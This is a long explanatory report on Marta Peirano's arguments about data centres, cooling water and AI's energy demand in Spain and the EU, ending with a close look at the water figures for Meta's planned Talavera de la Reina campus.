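# Marta Peirano on data centres, water and the environmental cost of AI in Spain

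## Who is Marta Peirano, and why do data centres need water and power?

Marta Peirano (Madrid, 1975) is a Spanish journalist and essayist who writes about technology and power. She is a columnist for the newspaper *El País* and comments on the politics of technology on Spain's public radio, RNE. Some of her work is about data centres, which are buildings full of servers, the computers that run online services and AI. She argues that large technology companies' expansion of these sites conflicts with Europe's climate and energy goals and leaves vital infrastructure under foreign control.

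Spain is a hard test for that argument. According to *Why We Don't Know AI's True Water Footprint* (Gabbott, 2024), Spain had Europe's fastest data centre growth in late 2024, while desertification threatened 78% of its land.

### From surveillance to buildings

Peirano's work on privacy led her to data centres. She was head of culture at the news site ADN.es and assistant editor at eldiario.es, and Hay Festival's *Marta Peirano in conversation with Patricia Pinto* (2023) lists her as a co-founder of two Berlin groups, Hacks/Hackers and Cryptoparty. In 2015 she published a cryptography manual for journalists, with a foreword by Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Her TEDx talk that year, on why anyone would spy on an ordinary person, has had more than four million views.

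Peirano moved from writing about spying to writing about infrastructure with *El enemigo conoce el sistema* ("The enemy knows the system", 2019), a bestseller in Spain. The title adapts a remark by the mathematician Claude Shannon, who advised engineers to design every system as if the enemy already understood it. Peirano reversed the idea to say that the companies understand the system but the public does not. The publisher's summary describes the internet as servers, antennas, routers and fibre-optic cables controlled by ever fewer companies, with data centres behind barbed wire and intellectual property law.

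For this reason, she objects to the phrase "the cloud". In La Marea's *Con la crisis climática, las fronteras serán muy fluidas y podrán vigilar*, an interview from 2019, she said that the name alone should make people suspicious, because many of them picture a kind of ether with particles of data floating in it. She made the same point about ownership to Taube and Woznicki in *Tackling Climate Change With Communal Technologies*, a few months after the book came out. She told them that "The Cloud is an embassy", because it stands on a country's soil but the local authorities cannot go in. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a data centre in Spain is subject to Spanish and EU law. Her complaint, that "You cannot police what you cannot see", was about enforcement.

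Peirano was already linking this to the climate in 2019, though not yet through cooling. She told La Marea that *El enemigo conoce el sistema* was a book about climate change, because companies were building their surveillance apparatus in anticipation of a world of mass migration and scarce resources, including water. She worried about who would control the water. In both conversations, the interviewers were the ones who raised the pollution or heat of server farms. By 2022 she was writing about the physical footprint herself. That year she published a working paper on Europe's digital infrastructure, *Hacia una nueva ilustración digital europea*, which covers data centres' energy use and emissions. She also published *Contra el futuro* ("Against the future"), a book against what she calls climate feudalism, a future in which a few companies control the means of living through the climate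 crisis. She told Pallarés (2022) that she had moved from technologies for managing people to technologies for managing the climate.

### Getting rid of the heat

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, because their chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. Data centres therefore need cooling day and night. Without it, the machines shut down or fail. Engineers give a data centre's size in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A hyperscale data centre, a very large complex built by or for one of the big cloud or AI companies, draws tens to hundreds of megawatts.

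*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of American data centres and their water supplies, describes two stages of cooling. The first carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger elsewhere in the building. Either fans blow air through the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) or pumps push liquid around a sealed circuit. Neither method consumes water. The second stage moves the heat out of the building, and the operator can choose how.

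In evaporative cooling, warm water trickles down inside a tower while fans draw outside air past it. A little of the water evaporates, which removes a lot of heat from the rest, and the cooled water goes back to collect more heat. The operator has to keep replacing the water that evaporates. Dissolved minerals stay behind and build up, so the operator also drains some of the water from time to time and replaces it with fresh water.

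Two different figures for a site's "water use" can both be right, because one may measure withdrawal and the other consumption. Withdrawal is all the water the site takes from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part that does not come back, which at a data centre is mostly vapour. Water that the site drains away counts as withdrawn but not as consumed. Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with roughly 12% for other users of public water systems. A household sends most of its water down the drain to a treatment plant, which can return it to the river. Withdrawing a litre for a cooling tower therefore depletes the river basin much more than withdrawing a litre for a shower.

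Dry cooling works like a car radiator. Hot liquid runs through finned tubes while fans blow outdoor air across them. It needs little or no water on site, but because heat flows only from warmer things to cooler ones, it works less well in hot weather. On a 40 °C afternoon, the operator will often have to run chillers, refrigeration machines whose compressors use a good deal of electricity. An evaporative tower works better in that heat because, in dry air, evaporation can cool water well below the air temperature.

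Gabbott compares water and electricity to the two ends of a see-saw. The size of the trade-off depends on the period measured. According to company disclosures collected by Han and colleagues, water cooling cuts electricity use by 25 to 35%, with most of the benefit in summer. Over a whole year the difference can be much smaller. One company has two sites in Nevada, and the one that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling uses 6.4 to 10.2% more total energy than the other for each unit that reaches its computers. Many operators mix the two methods. Amazon (2026) describes its data centres in Aragón, in north-eastern Spain, as air-cooled for most of the year, with water used only on the hottest days.

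### A day's water for 100 megawatts

Basic physics gives a rough idea of the quantities. Take a site that draws 100 MW and cools itself entirely by evaporation, and assume that:

- it runs at full power for 24 hours;
- all of its electricity turns into heat;
- all of that heat leaves by evaporating water, and none as warm air;
- one litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules (MJ) as it evaporates, which is about right for warm weather.

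A watt is one joule per second, so 100 MW over the 86,400 seconds of a day comes to 8.64 million MJ. Dividing by 2.4 MJ per litre gives 3.6 million litres of water consumed by evaporation, or nearly one and a half Olympic swimming pools. If evaporation accounts for 75% of the water withdrawn, the site has to take in 4.8 million litres.

The third assumption raises the estimate, since in a real tower some of the heat leaves as warm air, especially in cool weather. The result still falls within Han and colleagues' range for the peak water supply that 100 MW of computing needs, which is 0.5 to 2.5 million US gallons (1.9 to 9.5 million litres) a day. They add that the figure can exceed 5 million gallons (19 million litres) in a hot climate, far more than the servers' heat alone could evaporate. This is probably because some designs use evaporation to cool outside air before it enters the building,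 so the water has to absorb heat from the outside air as well as from the servers. In a Spanish summer, the cooling design may therefore affect water use as much as the number of megawatts does.

The same arithmetic gives 1.5 litres for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. Companies publish a similar ratio, water usage effectiveness, which is a year's on-site water consumption divided by the energy the computers used. Han and colleagues compiled 2024 values for twelve large operators in the United States, ranging from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kWh. All are below 1.5, as expected, because yearly averages include winter nights and dry-cooled sites. The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest, so a figure for the "typical" data centre is a poor guide to any particular one.

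### Water elsewhere, and water in August

Dry cooling moves some of a data centre's water use elsewhere, because it needs extra electricity and power stations that run on steam generally need cooling water too. Han and colleagues note that generating a data centre's electricity usually takes more water than the centre uses on site, although most of that water is not of drinking quality. It may also come from a different river basin. Solar panels and wind turbines use very little water, so how much dry cooling saves overall depends on how the grid's electricity is generated. Gabbott sees a dilemma for operators, because a hot, sunny region requires more cooling but has plenty of solar power, and the reverse is true of a cool one. An estimate that includes electricity generation can be several times larger than one that covers only the site, and both can be correct.

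Timing matters at least as much for the nearby town. A water utility has to build its pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, which is also when a data centre uses the most water. Han and colleagues find that demand on the peak day is often six times the daily average and sometimes more than ten times. If the 100 MW site above takes its 4.8 million litres only on the hottest day, and that is six times its average, it uses an average of 0.8 million litres a day, or about 290 million a year. A company could truthfully report the annual figure, but the utility could not work out from it how big its pipes need to be.

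The same contrast appears across the United States. Han and colleagues project that, at current water intensity, data centres will account for only about 1% of annual withdrawals from American public water systems in 2030, but will need new peak capacity comparable to New York City's average daily supply. This report has no equivalent projection for Spain, but the strain on supply at peak times should be worse there, if anything, because the hottest weeks are also dry ones in which farmers are irrigating.

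### What AI changes

AI servers use much more power than ordinary servers in the same space. They rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and run very hot. Precise public figures for power per rack are hard to find. A reader's comment on the newsletter scantra gives 5 to 20 kilowatts for an ordinary cloud rack and 100 or more for an AI rack, but this is only a rough guide. At 100 kilowatts, a rack gives off as much heat as fifty domestic fan heaters. Air cannot easily carry that much heat away, and Han and colleagues report that dense AI servers often need liquid cooling, with pipes running up to the chip. Air still has to remove about a fifth or more of the heat in such racks.

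This can reduce the water needed per unit of computing. Liquid-cooled AI servers tolerate warmer coolant than air-cooled ones do, so outdoor air alone can provide the cooling for more of the year. But total water use can still be high, because AI companies now plan gigawatt (1,000 MW) campuses, ten times the size of a 100 MW site, and outdoor air may not be enough on the hottest days.

The phrase "closed loop", which developers like to use, may describe only the first stage of cooling, inside the building. Han and colleagues cite a campus under construction in Indiana whose owner advertises a closed-loop system that recirculates the same water. The owner has also secured 8 million gallons (about 30 million litres) a day for evaporative cooling in peak heat, though the local water system will not be able to deliver all of that until 2031.

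### Why the published figures are incomplete

Peirano was talking about what happens on the servers when she said that nobody can police what they cannot see, but the point also applies fairly well to data centres' water use. According to Gabbott, only 41% of data centre operators reported any water metric in 2023. The published figures are mostly company-wide averages, and they can change. One version of Amazon's 2026 fact sheet for Aragón gives 0.12 litres per kWh for its European sites, while an earlier version gives 0.04, though the two may cover different years. A resident of Aragón cannot use either figure to find out how much water the nearest site takes in July.

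A 2023 revision of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive was supposed to fix this by obliging operators to report their energy and water use to the authorities. But *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that the detailed rules that followed in March 2024 require the European Commission and the member states to keep the figures for each data centre confidential. The public gets national totals instead. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had both proposed such an article, and the Commission added it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause could breach EU transparency rules, particularly the bloc's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information.

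The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, it privately believes that operators might stop reporting if the figures became public. Poor reporting under the current secrecy weakens that argument. Only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, have reported so far, and the Commission considers just 80% of the data reliable. If the unreliable data are spread evenly, even the authorities have reliable figures for fewer than three in ten eligible sites.

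Gabbott found in 2024 that the Spanish government appeared to be keeping data centre operators' data private under its trade secrets law. Catalan law protects industrial users' water figures because they are connected to tax records. Under pressure from journalists, the Catalan Water Agency released the names of large consumers but not the amounts they used. Aurora Gómez, founder of the collective Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your cloud dries my river"), says that campaigners in Aragón found requests for wells without inspection while preparing objections to data centre projects. "We don’t really know how much water they waste," Gómez says in Zientzia.eus' *Data centers*.

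In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the confidentiality clause. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the Commission was then revising the rules and had signalled that it would leave the clause largely intact. The Commission does plan to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres, based on a few indicators.

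## What does Peirano argue about data centres and the climate, and do her figures hold?

Peirano made her fullest case against data centres in *Hacia una nueva ilustración digital europea* ("Towards a new European digital enlightenment"), a working paper for two Spanish organisations, Fundación Carolina and Oxfam Intermón. It was published in September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Europe was preparing for a winter without Russian gas. She argued that the big technology companies could not keep expanding their clouds in Europe if the EU was to comply with its climate law and secure its energy supply. The paper mentions water only as something that communities might manage better if they shared data about it, and does not discuss its use for cooling data centres.

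### Cables, clouds and the right to inspect

Peirano begins with who owns the submarine cables. Telephone companies such as Telefónica and France Telecom used to build them together, and in her account they kept treating the network as a public service even after privatisation began in 1997. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft took the lead from about 2017. She writes that they prioritised fast links between their own data centres and the main exchange points over public service. Her table lists twenty cables for Google, which owns six outright and shares the other fourteen, so consortia still exist but now include technology companies.

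The cloud itself is more concentrated. Peirano says Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 69% of the European market, while the largest local provider, Deutsche Telekom, has no more than 2%. The EU's answer was Gaia-X, a project launched in 2019 to build a European cloud ecosystem, but Gaia-X admitted the American and Chinese giants as members in 2021. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American providers to give US authorities data they hold, even on servers in Europe. Peirano says this can happen without justification or notice. This is slightly overstated, since the authorities need a warrant or another legal order, but a European ministry whose files are on those servers has little say in whether they are handed over.

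Peirano defines sovereignty over a network as the right to enter, intervene in, regulate and inspect it. She argues that Europe lacks this right because it does not own the infrastructure and because intellectual property law shields that infrastructure from inspection. The New York Times (2025) reported that almost 60% of the world's 1,244 largest data centres were outside the United States by mid-2025, and that companies had taken their building boom to countries with less oversight.

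Ownership explains less of the problem than Peirano suggests, though. Schmidt and Joyner uncovered the secrecy over each site's energy and water figures, which comes from a clause in the EU's own rules. That clause protects European operators as well as American ones, so the figures could stay secret even if the EU owned every server on its territory.

Peirano's climate case takes up only four paragraphs. By 2017 the EU had cut its emissions to nearly 22% below 1990 levels, and its climate law requires a cut of at least 55% by 2030. But Amazon emitted 18% more in 2021 than in 2020, and 40% more than in 2019, when it promised to reach net zero by 2040. Peirano adds that cloud computing already produces 2% to 4% of world emissions and that computing's energy demand doubles every two months. She concludes that the planned cuts are incompatible with the platforms' growth. The war made this more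 urgent, because the EU was proposing to cut consumption by 15% in case Russia turned off the gas.

### Climate feudalism and the remedies

The political idea behind the paper comes from *Contra el futuro*, Peirano's book against climate feudalism, published the same year. According to Random House's summary, solutions to global warming exist, but the major technologies of our time cannot help because their makers designed them to manage people during the climate crisis, not the crisis itself. Peirano told Pallarés that she rejects a future in which a handful of millionaires live in gated communities in the stratosphere, out of reach of the billions whom climate change has impoverished and displaced. She thought this future appealed to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, because people living there would depend on technology for everything.

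Her alternative is fairly practical, at least for water. She looked for technically capable places that were running out of water and found Cape Town. She says the city got through by making residents aware that they needed to manage water together. She would put smart sensors in every home, so that people could watch their consumption as closely as some watch cryptocurrency prices, and neighbours could tell whether they were paying for a leak. Sensors can also monitor people, so it matters a great deal who holds the readings.

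The working paper takes up that question. It ends with pairs of scenarios, a dystopia and one or more utopias, which she offers as a basis for debate and not as draft laws. In the bleakest, five companies run everything from national security to cities' energy and waste, and people belong to a company more than to a country. Against this she sets several remedies:

- **A forced sale.** The EU would make Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple sell their European operations to a cooperative of local technology firms.
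- **Small networks.** Hundreds of thousands of local, community-run networks would work alongside the commercial internet without depending on it. Some would serve energy producers or water managers, and some would switch on only in a disaster.
- **Data in common.** Communities would pool data on water, energy and care, under the scrutiny of scientists, courts and the press, and would destroy databases that violate civil rights, such as biometric ones.

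The precedent for the forced sale is Donald Trump's attempt in 2020 to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. Peirano argues that Europe has better grounds than Trump had, because Edward Snowden's leaks proved that the US government had spied through American platforms, whereas Trump had no proof against TikTok. But neither of Trump's orders had led to a sale by the time she wrote. It is also hard to see who would buy, since by her figures the three American cloud leaders are together about 35 times the size of the largest local provider.

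These remedies are mostly about control and would do little for emissions by themselves. A server uses the same electricity under a new owner, and small server rooms tend to use more energy for cooling, per unit of computing, than hyperscale sites do. Emissions would fall only if the new networks did less computing or ran on cleaner power. Aurora Gómez of Tu Nube Seca Mi Río accepts this, and told Zientzia.eus that the way forward was "digital degrowth", with AI limited to specific uses such as research. Peirano's utopias would, if anything, require more computing, since they include publicly funded automation and a thousand small technology companies. She wants public investment to co-finance energy networks that feed their surplus into the grid, but she connects that to public transport, not servers.

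Her position had not changed much by March 2026, when she gave a long interview to the podcast El hilo about AI in war and policing. She complained that a few people had hijacked the development of AI and turned it into an arms race that needs "an impossible amount of resources", but did not discuss the water or electricity that data centres use. She wanted AI to develop as the internet had, as a decentralised, collective project, and repeated that the problem was political, not technical.

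One passage complicates the argument about sovereignty in the 2022 working paper, where private control of the cloud was simply a danger to democracy. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, had refused to let the US government use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. Peirano pointed out that a state cannot buy such a model and use it as it likes, as it could a tank, because the model runs on a cloud that is generally outside the state's premises. The company therefore shares responsibility for what the government does with it. She saw this as an unlikely opportunity for companies to restrain an authoritarian government.

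### Checking the numbers

In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, one speaker complained that coverage of data centres keeps "reporting gigantic numbers without context". Peirano's figure for Amazon has this problem. She gives the company's 2021 emissions as 71.54 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as 180 gas-fired power stations produce in a year, and then turns directly to its lead in cloud computing. But the total covers all of Amazon, including its warehouses, delivery vans and aircraft. She quotes the company's explanation that it had grown at unprecedented speed to meet customers' needs in the pandemic, which is at least as much about deliveries as about data centres. The figure is good evidence that Amazon was moving away from its net-zero promise, since emissions rose by roughly 20 million tonnes in two years, but it doesn't show how much of that came from data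 centres.

Peirano's figure for the cloud's share of world emissions, 2% to 4%, or more than aviation, is probably several times too high. She takes it from a 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*. The study and the passages she quotes from it are about information and communications technology (ICT), which includes phones, televisions, home computers and telecoms networks as well as data centres.

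Data centres' emissions can be roughly estimated from their electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts that use at about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) worldwide in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). At 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the world average, that comes to about 220 million tonnes, or around 0.4% of the more than 50 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases the world emits each year. Building the sites and making the servers adds to this, but even doubling the result leaves it below 1%. The estimate is for 2025, when data centres used more electricity than in 2022.

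Peirano then says that the share will reach 15% to 30% in some countries by 2030, citing a 2019 commentary by Kamiya and Kvarnström for the IEA. The figure almost certainly means a share of electricity, because that range is quite believable and Ireland is already within it. As a share of emissions, it is close to impossible, because most of a data centre's operating emissions come from the power stations that supply it. In a country where power stations produce a quarter of all emissions, data centres that used 30% of the electricity would account for 7% or 8% of emissions. To reach 30% of emissions, they would have to use more electricity than the country generates.

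Peirano's worst number is the doubling every two months, for which she gives no source. Six doublings a year is 64-fold growth. If AI had used just one terawatt-hour in the year to September 2022, at that rate it would have been using over 32,000 TWh a year by March 2025, more than all the electricity the world generates. She may have had in mind one of the estimates from that period that the computation used to train the largest AI models was doubling every few months. But training the largest models was a small part of all computing, and chips were getting more efficient, so energy use grew far more slowly.

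The actual growth is fast enough to worry about. In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. An increase from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years is growth of about 16% a year, which doubles demand in slightly under five years. Ribeiro (2026), in *La voraz inteligencia artificial*, cites a UN forecast that also predicts demand will double by 2030.

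Others confuse categories as Peirano does. Ribeiro says that the AI industry consumed 448 "terawatts" in 2025. He should have written terawatt-hours, and the amount is nearly as large as the IEA's total of 485 TWh for all the world's data centres, most of which do much besides AI. Zientzia.eus says that data centres use 3% to 5% of the world's energy, but 485 TWh is only about 1.6% of the world's electricity, and electricity is a minority of the energy that people use. Nearly all the mistakes are exaggerations, which makes it easier for the companies to dismiss the sounder criticism.

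### Can the EU meet its target if data centres keep growing?

Peirano's conclusion could still be right after the figures are corrected, because a small source of emissions can matter if it grows while all the others have to shrink. To get from a 22% cut to a 55% cut, the EU has to reduce its 2017 emissions by a further 42% in thirteen years, which leaves little room for new sources.

Still, "incompatible" does not follow from her evidence. Amazon's emissions are worldwide and include those of delivery vans in the United States, while the target covers only emissions on EU territory. By her figures, the EU's emissions also fell by 22% while the American companies were building up their European clouds, so the two can happen together.

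She also leaves out the EU's cap on power-station emissions. Under the Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, power stations and heavy industry must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU reduces the supply of new allowances over time. If a new data centre makes a gas-fired power station run for longer, the station needs more allowances, which pushes up their price. Some other plant, perhaps a cement works or a coal-fired station, then cuts its emissions because that has become cheaper than buying allowances. In the simplest version of the system, total emissions stay the same and the only effect is to make the target more expensive to meet, partly for people who never use the data centre.

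The real cap is looser than that. It does not cover the emissions from making chips in Asia. The EU also cancels some surplus allowances, so a data centre may use allowances that would otherwise have been cancelled, which would raise total emissions. And if the price of allowances climbs high enough, governments may come under pressure to relax the cap. On balance, data centres seem to make the 2030 target harder and more expensive to reach, but they do not seem to rule it out.

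Peirano's point about energy security is stronger, because a limit on emissions doesn't increase the supply of gas. In the autumn of 2022, any extra evening demand for electricity probably meant burning more gas that Europe was struggling to buy. How far this still applies to a particular site depends on when it uses electricity and whether solar panels, wind or batteries help supply it.

### Ireland and its wind farms

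The strongest argument for a conclusion like Peirano's is missing from the working paper. The original cap has not covered cars and home boilers, and the main way to cut their emissions is to run transport and heating on clean electricity. If data centres take the new wind and solar power first, less is left for everyone else. Gómez says in Zientzia.eus that the companies are "thwarting the energy transition because they're taking away the energy".

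Her example is Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European data centres. According to Zientzia.eus, Ireland's 82 data centres used 21% of the country's electricity in 2023, and the IEA expected their share to reach 32% by 2026. Between 2017 and 2023, they used all the additional electricity that Irish wind farms generated.

"Absorbed" here means that data centres' consumption grew by at least as much as wind generation did, since nobody can trace a wind farm's output to a particular building. In effect, the extra output from six years of new Irish turbines met new demand instead of replacing gas. Irish power stations still emitted less by the end of the period, because the country burned less coal and peat and imported more electricity. If data centres' demand had stayed flat, the same turbines would have cut emissions further.

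The comparison assumes that Ireland would have built the turbines anyway. Technology companies often sign long contracts to buy the output of a wind or solar farm before it exists, and developers use those contracts to borrow the money to build it. A data centre supplied this way doesn't take electricity from other customers. But if a company buys power from a wind farm that was already running, it adds no new supply, and other customers get more of their electricity from gas. To address this, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) put out for consultation in August a draft Spanish decree that would require data centres to use renewable power from newly built plants.

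Even new plants do not fully solve the problem, because companies generally match their consumption to renewable generation over a year. To match a data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock, a wind farm that averages 30% of its maximum output needs a capacity of about 333 MW. On a windy night the farm produces over 200 MW more than the data centre uses, but on a still night the data centre draws its full 100 MW from other plants, which in Ireland are usually gas-fired.

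## How much water would Meta's data centre at Talavera de la Reina use, and who opposed it?

Meta plans to build a hyperscale data centre at Talavera de la Reina, a city of about 84,000 people in Castilla-La Mancha, south-west of Madrid. Under the design approved by the regional government, the data centre would use at most 40.6 million litres of water a year, about 0.6% of the city's water allocation. Press reports have given a figure of about 665 million litres a year, but that came from an earlier forecast for a whole 191-hectare development, in which the data centre accounted for 200 million litres.

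### The site and its permits

The site is the mostly unbuilt second phase of the Torrehierro industrial estate, between the A-5 motorway and the village of Gamonal. Meta's Spanish subsidiary, Zarza Networks, would build two large server buildings at the southern end. Solar panels, a park along a stream, roads and plots for public facilities would surround them. The campus would draw up to 240 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 240 MW.

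The permits have taken more than four years:

- **June 2022.** The regional cabinet declared the project to be of regional interest.
- **November 2023.** The region's environment department issued its strategic environmental report, the Consejería de Desarrollo Sostenible's *Resolución de 22/11/2023, de la Dirección General de Calidad Ambiental* (2023). It found that changing the city's land-use plan for Meta would have no significant environmental effects if the company kept to certain conditions.
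- **March 2024.** The same department issued the environmental impact declaration, the Consejería de Desarrollo Sostenible's *Resolución de 20/03/2024, de la Dirección General de Calidad Ambiental* (2024), and judged the project viable.
- **October 2024.** The regional cabinet gave final approval.
- **August 2026.** The region's public works department, the Consejería de Fomento (2026), approved the redrawing of the plots.

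Construction had not started by the time of Zarza Networks' *II Informe de seguimiento de trabajos ambientales* (February 2026) or its *III Informe de seguimiento de trabajos ambientales* (2026), which covers the first half of the year. The company had planted trial shrubs and put a wooden ramp in an irrigation pond to stop young imperial eagles drowning, but had not begun applying for its water and wastewater permits. In December the region started expropriating farmland for power lines and access roads, as Bachiller reported in *Comienza el proceso de expropiaciones en Talavera de la Reina* (2026).

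The environmental impact declaration lapses if work does not start within four years, by about March 2028. Baxtel's *Meta*, a trade directory entry, lists 2027 as the start of work and 2031 as the opening of the first part of the campus.

### Where the 665 million litres came from

The Olive Press' *Meta’s planned data centre for Toledo town* (2023) reported that the data centre would need some 660 million litres a year to run. The Green European Journal later gave 665.4 million litres of drinking water, also for the data centre alone (and a site of 191,000 hectares, which is a thousand times too big). The strategic environmental report breaks the figure down, and compares the plan of March 2023 with the one that Zarza Networks submitted that October:

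| | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, per year | 199.9 million litres | 40.6 million litres |
| Rest of the site, per year | 465.5 million litres | 463.9 million litres |
| Whole site, per year | 665.4 million litres | 504.5 million litres |
| Data centre, peak flow | 195 litres a second | 22 litres a second |
| Whole site, peak flow | 232 litres a second | 59 litres a second |

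(The revised plan also takes 7 million litres a year from wells to water the park, which brings the total to 511.5 million.)

Most of the water was for the "rest of the site" (the public facilities, one commercial plot, the roads and the park) rather than Meta's servers. Nobody had decided what to build on most of these plots, so the planners applied a standard water allowance to each type of land. In the revised plan, the rest of the site accounts for 92% of the total. Critics can reasonably count this water, since it belongs to the development that the region approved, but it is a poor guide to what a data centre uses.

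Annual use of 665.4 million litres averages about 21 litres a second. The peak flow of 232 litres a second is about eleven times that, so treating it as a constant rate would overstate annual use at 7.3 billion litres, more than the city's entire allocation of 6.3 billion.

In the first plan, the data centre's own peak water use was about 31 times its average. At the peak rate of 195 litres a second, it would have used a year's water in twelve days. This suggests a design that needed almost no water for most of the year and a great deal on the hottest afternoons. The design was probably the hybrid system that Zarza Networks considered and rejected, in which air passes through wetted pads before it reaches the dry coolers.

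### Why the peak matters in a drought

At 195 litres a second, the first design could have used 4.2 million litres in six hours on a hot afternoon, about a quarter of the city's average daily allocation of 17.3 million litres. The annual figure of 200 million litres, or 3% of the allocation, doesn't show this peak. Peak demand strains the pipes and treatment works, while the total drawn over the summer affects how fast the reservoirs fall in a drought.

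Local farmers run short of water in hot weather. Luis Miguel Pinero grows organic vegetables near Talavera with water from the Alberche, the tributary of the Tagus that would also supply the data centre. He told the Green European Journal that recent restrictions had come mainly at the end of August and in September, when the Alberche's reserves were too low. The authorities then diverted water from the Tagus, which he said was too polluted for him to use.

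Zarza Networks dealt with most of this problem by redesigning the data centre to use dry cooling, which cut the water needed for cooling to 0.6 million litres a year. The data centre's annual water use fell by 80% and its peak flow by almost 90%. The Green European Journal reported a 24% reduction, which is correct for the whole site but understates the change at the data centre itself.

Nearly all of the rest would be drinking water for the buildings. Of the 40.6 million litres withdrawn each year, Zarza Networks expects to send 38.4 million to the sewers and consume only about 2.2 million. But farmers who depend on the Alberche couldn't use the treated water, because it would flow into the Tagus.

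The forecast of 40 million litres of drinking water a year looks high, if anything. Meta expects to employ 250 permanent staff, so this amounts to nearly 440 litres per person per day, more than three times what a typical Spaniard uses at home. Either the planners left a wide margin or the figure includes other uses.

Talavera's water allocation is about 75,000 litres per resident per year, so the data centre would take the allocation of about 540 residents. Farming uses far more, as the irrigated land around Talavera covers thousands of hectares. If a hectare of irrigated crops needs about 6 million litres a year, a plausible round figure for central Spain, the data centre's water would irrigate less than seven hectares, and the 665 million litres of the first plan would have irrigated about 110.

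These are forecasts, and companies have got such forecasts badly wrong. The Green European Journal reports that in 2021 journalists found a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands using four times as much water as the company had announced. A fourfold error at Talavera would mean about 162 million litres a year, or 2.6% of the allocation. That would embarrass Meta but would not leave the city without water. A return to water-based cooling would be more serious because it could bring back the summer peak.

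Dry cooling also needs more electricity, and the solar panels on the site will supply little of the campus's power. They have a peak output of 31.6 MW and would probably generate about 55 million kWh a year. The campus would use about 2.1 billion kWh if it ran at maximum demand all year. Even at half that load, the panels would supply about 5% of its electricity.

### The Tagus authority's warning

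The Green European Journal reported that the Tagus basin authority issued a warning about the project in 2023, and that the first plan would leave very little water for anything else. The authority's report of 30 May 2023, as the environment department summarises it, was more conditional. Talavera is allocated 6.3 billion litres a year, within a limit of 7.11 billion for a group of towns. The Alberche system could supply the new demand if the group stayed within that limit. If not, the authority would need to see how the developer proposed to meet the demand and would have to issue a new report.

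Whether the project passes this test depends on how much water the towns already use. When the department assessed the authority's report, it cited the limits but not current consumption. It relied on the revised plan's smaller demand and on a statement from Aqualia, the company that runs the city's water service, that the network could supply 640 million litres a year. That statement concerned the capacity of Aqualia's pipes and treatment works, and is little evidence of how much water the reservoirs will hold in a dry year.

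Miguel Ángel Hernández of the environmental group Ecologistas en Acción raised that objection, telling the Green European Journal that the calculations assumed an average of wet and dry years, while the Tagus basin was heading for less water and worse droughts. He also thought the project would take Talavera's supply to its limit. His point about the averages is sound, and it applies to every new user in the city. His claim about the limit is harder to support for the data centre alone, which would use 0.6% of the allocation, than for the whole site, which would use 8%.

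Meta's project would increase water demand compared with what was already on the site. The department's strategic report instead describes an "important reduction", from between 2.3 and 3.0 billion litres a year to about 0.5 billion. The larger figures come from the 2008 plan for a conventional industrial estate, of which only 18 hectares had been developed.

In March 2024 the region accepted the finding in Zarza Networks' own impact study that the effect on water would be "compatible". In Spanish environmental assessment, this is the mildest category of negative impact, for effects that stop as soon as the activity does and need no corrective measures. The Consejería de Desarrollo Sostenible concluded that the company had assessed the impact adequately, but did not itself determine whether Talavera had water to spare. The rating seems fair given the revised figures. Any new abstraction from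 rivers or wells still needs a concession from the Tagus basin authority.

### What the special status means for objectors

A Project of Singular Interest moves the main decision from the city to the region. Normally, a developer whose scheme conflicts with the municipal plan has to get the plan changed, but here the regional cabinet's approval changes it automatically. The Consejo Consultivo de Castilla-La Mancha's *Dictamen N.º 213/2024* (2024), a legal opinion the region needed because the project rearranged green spaces, sets out the steps. The cabinet first declares a private project to be of regional interest. The public works department then gives initial approval and opens a consultation, other public bodies submit reports, and the cabinet takes the final decision.

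The city council certified in April 2022 that the first of these steps had drawn no objections, only expressions of support. Zarza Networks submitted the full project on 22 March 2023, and the region gave it initial approval six days later. The public then had thirty working days to comment. The file that the cabinet eventually approved runs to 8,731 sheets.

Thirty-five written objections came from people and businesses affected by the project, and one from the bird conservation group SEO/BirdLife. According to the Consejo Consultivo de Castilla-La Mancha, the neighbours objected to the high-voltage line and its effects on health and the environment. The concern about water, which dominated the press coverage, came from SEO/BirdLife. The group asked for lower consumption, compensation for the river basin and underground power cables. Zarza Networks refused to bury the cables because a fault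 underground can take months to repair, and the environment department accepted this.

Meta, the developer, played an unusually large part in answering its critics. It drafted a reply to every objection, and the regional planning service then issued its own report. The regional government, the Junta de Castilla-La Mancha, stated in its *Nota aclaratoria al cumplimiento de la normativa ambiental* (2026) that the main reasons for its approval were in the annex Meta had written, so objectors have to read Meta's replies to learn why the region rejected their arguments.

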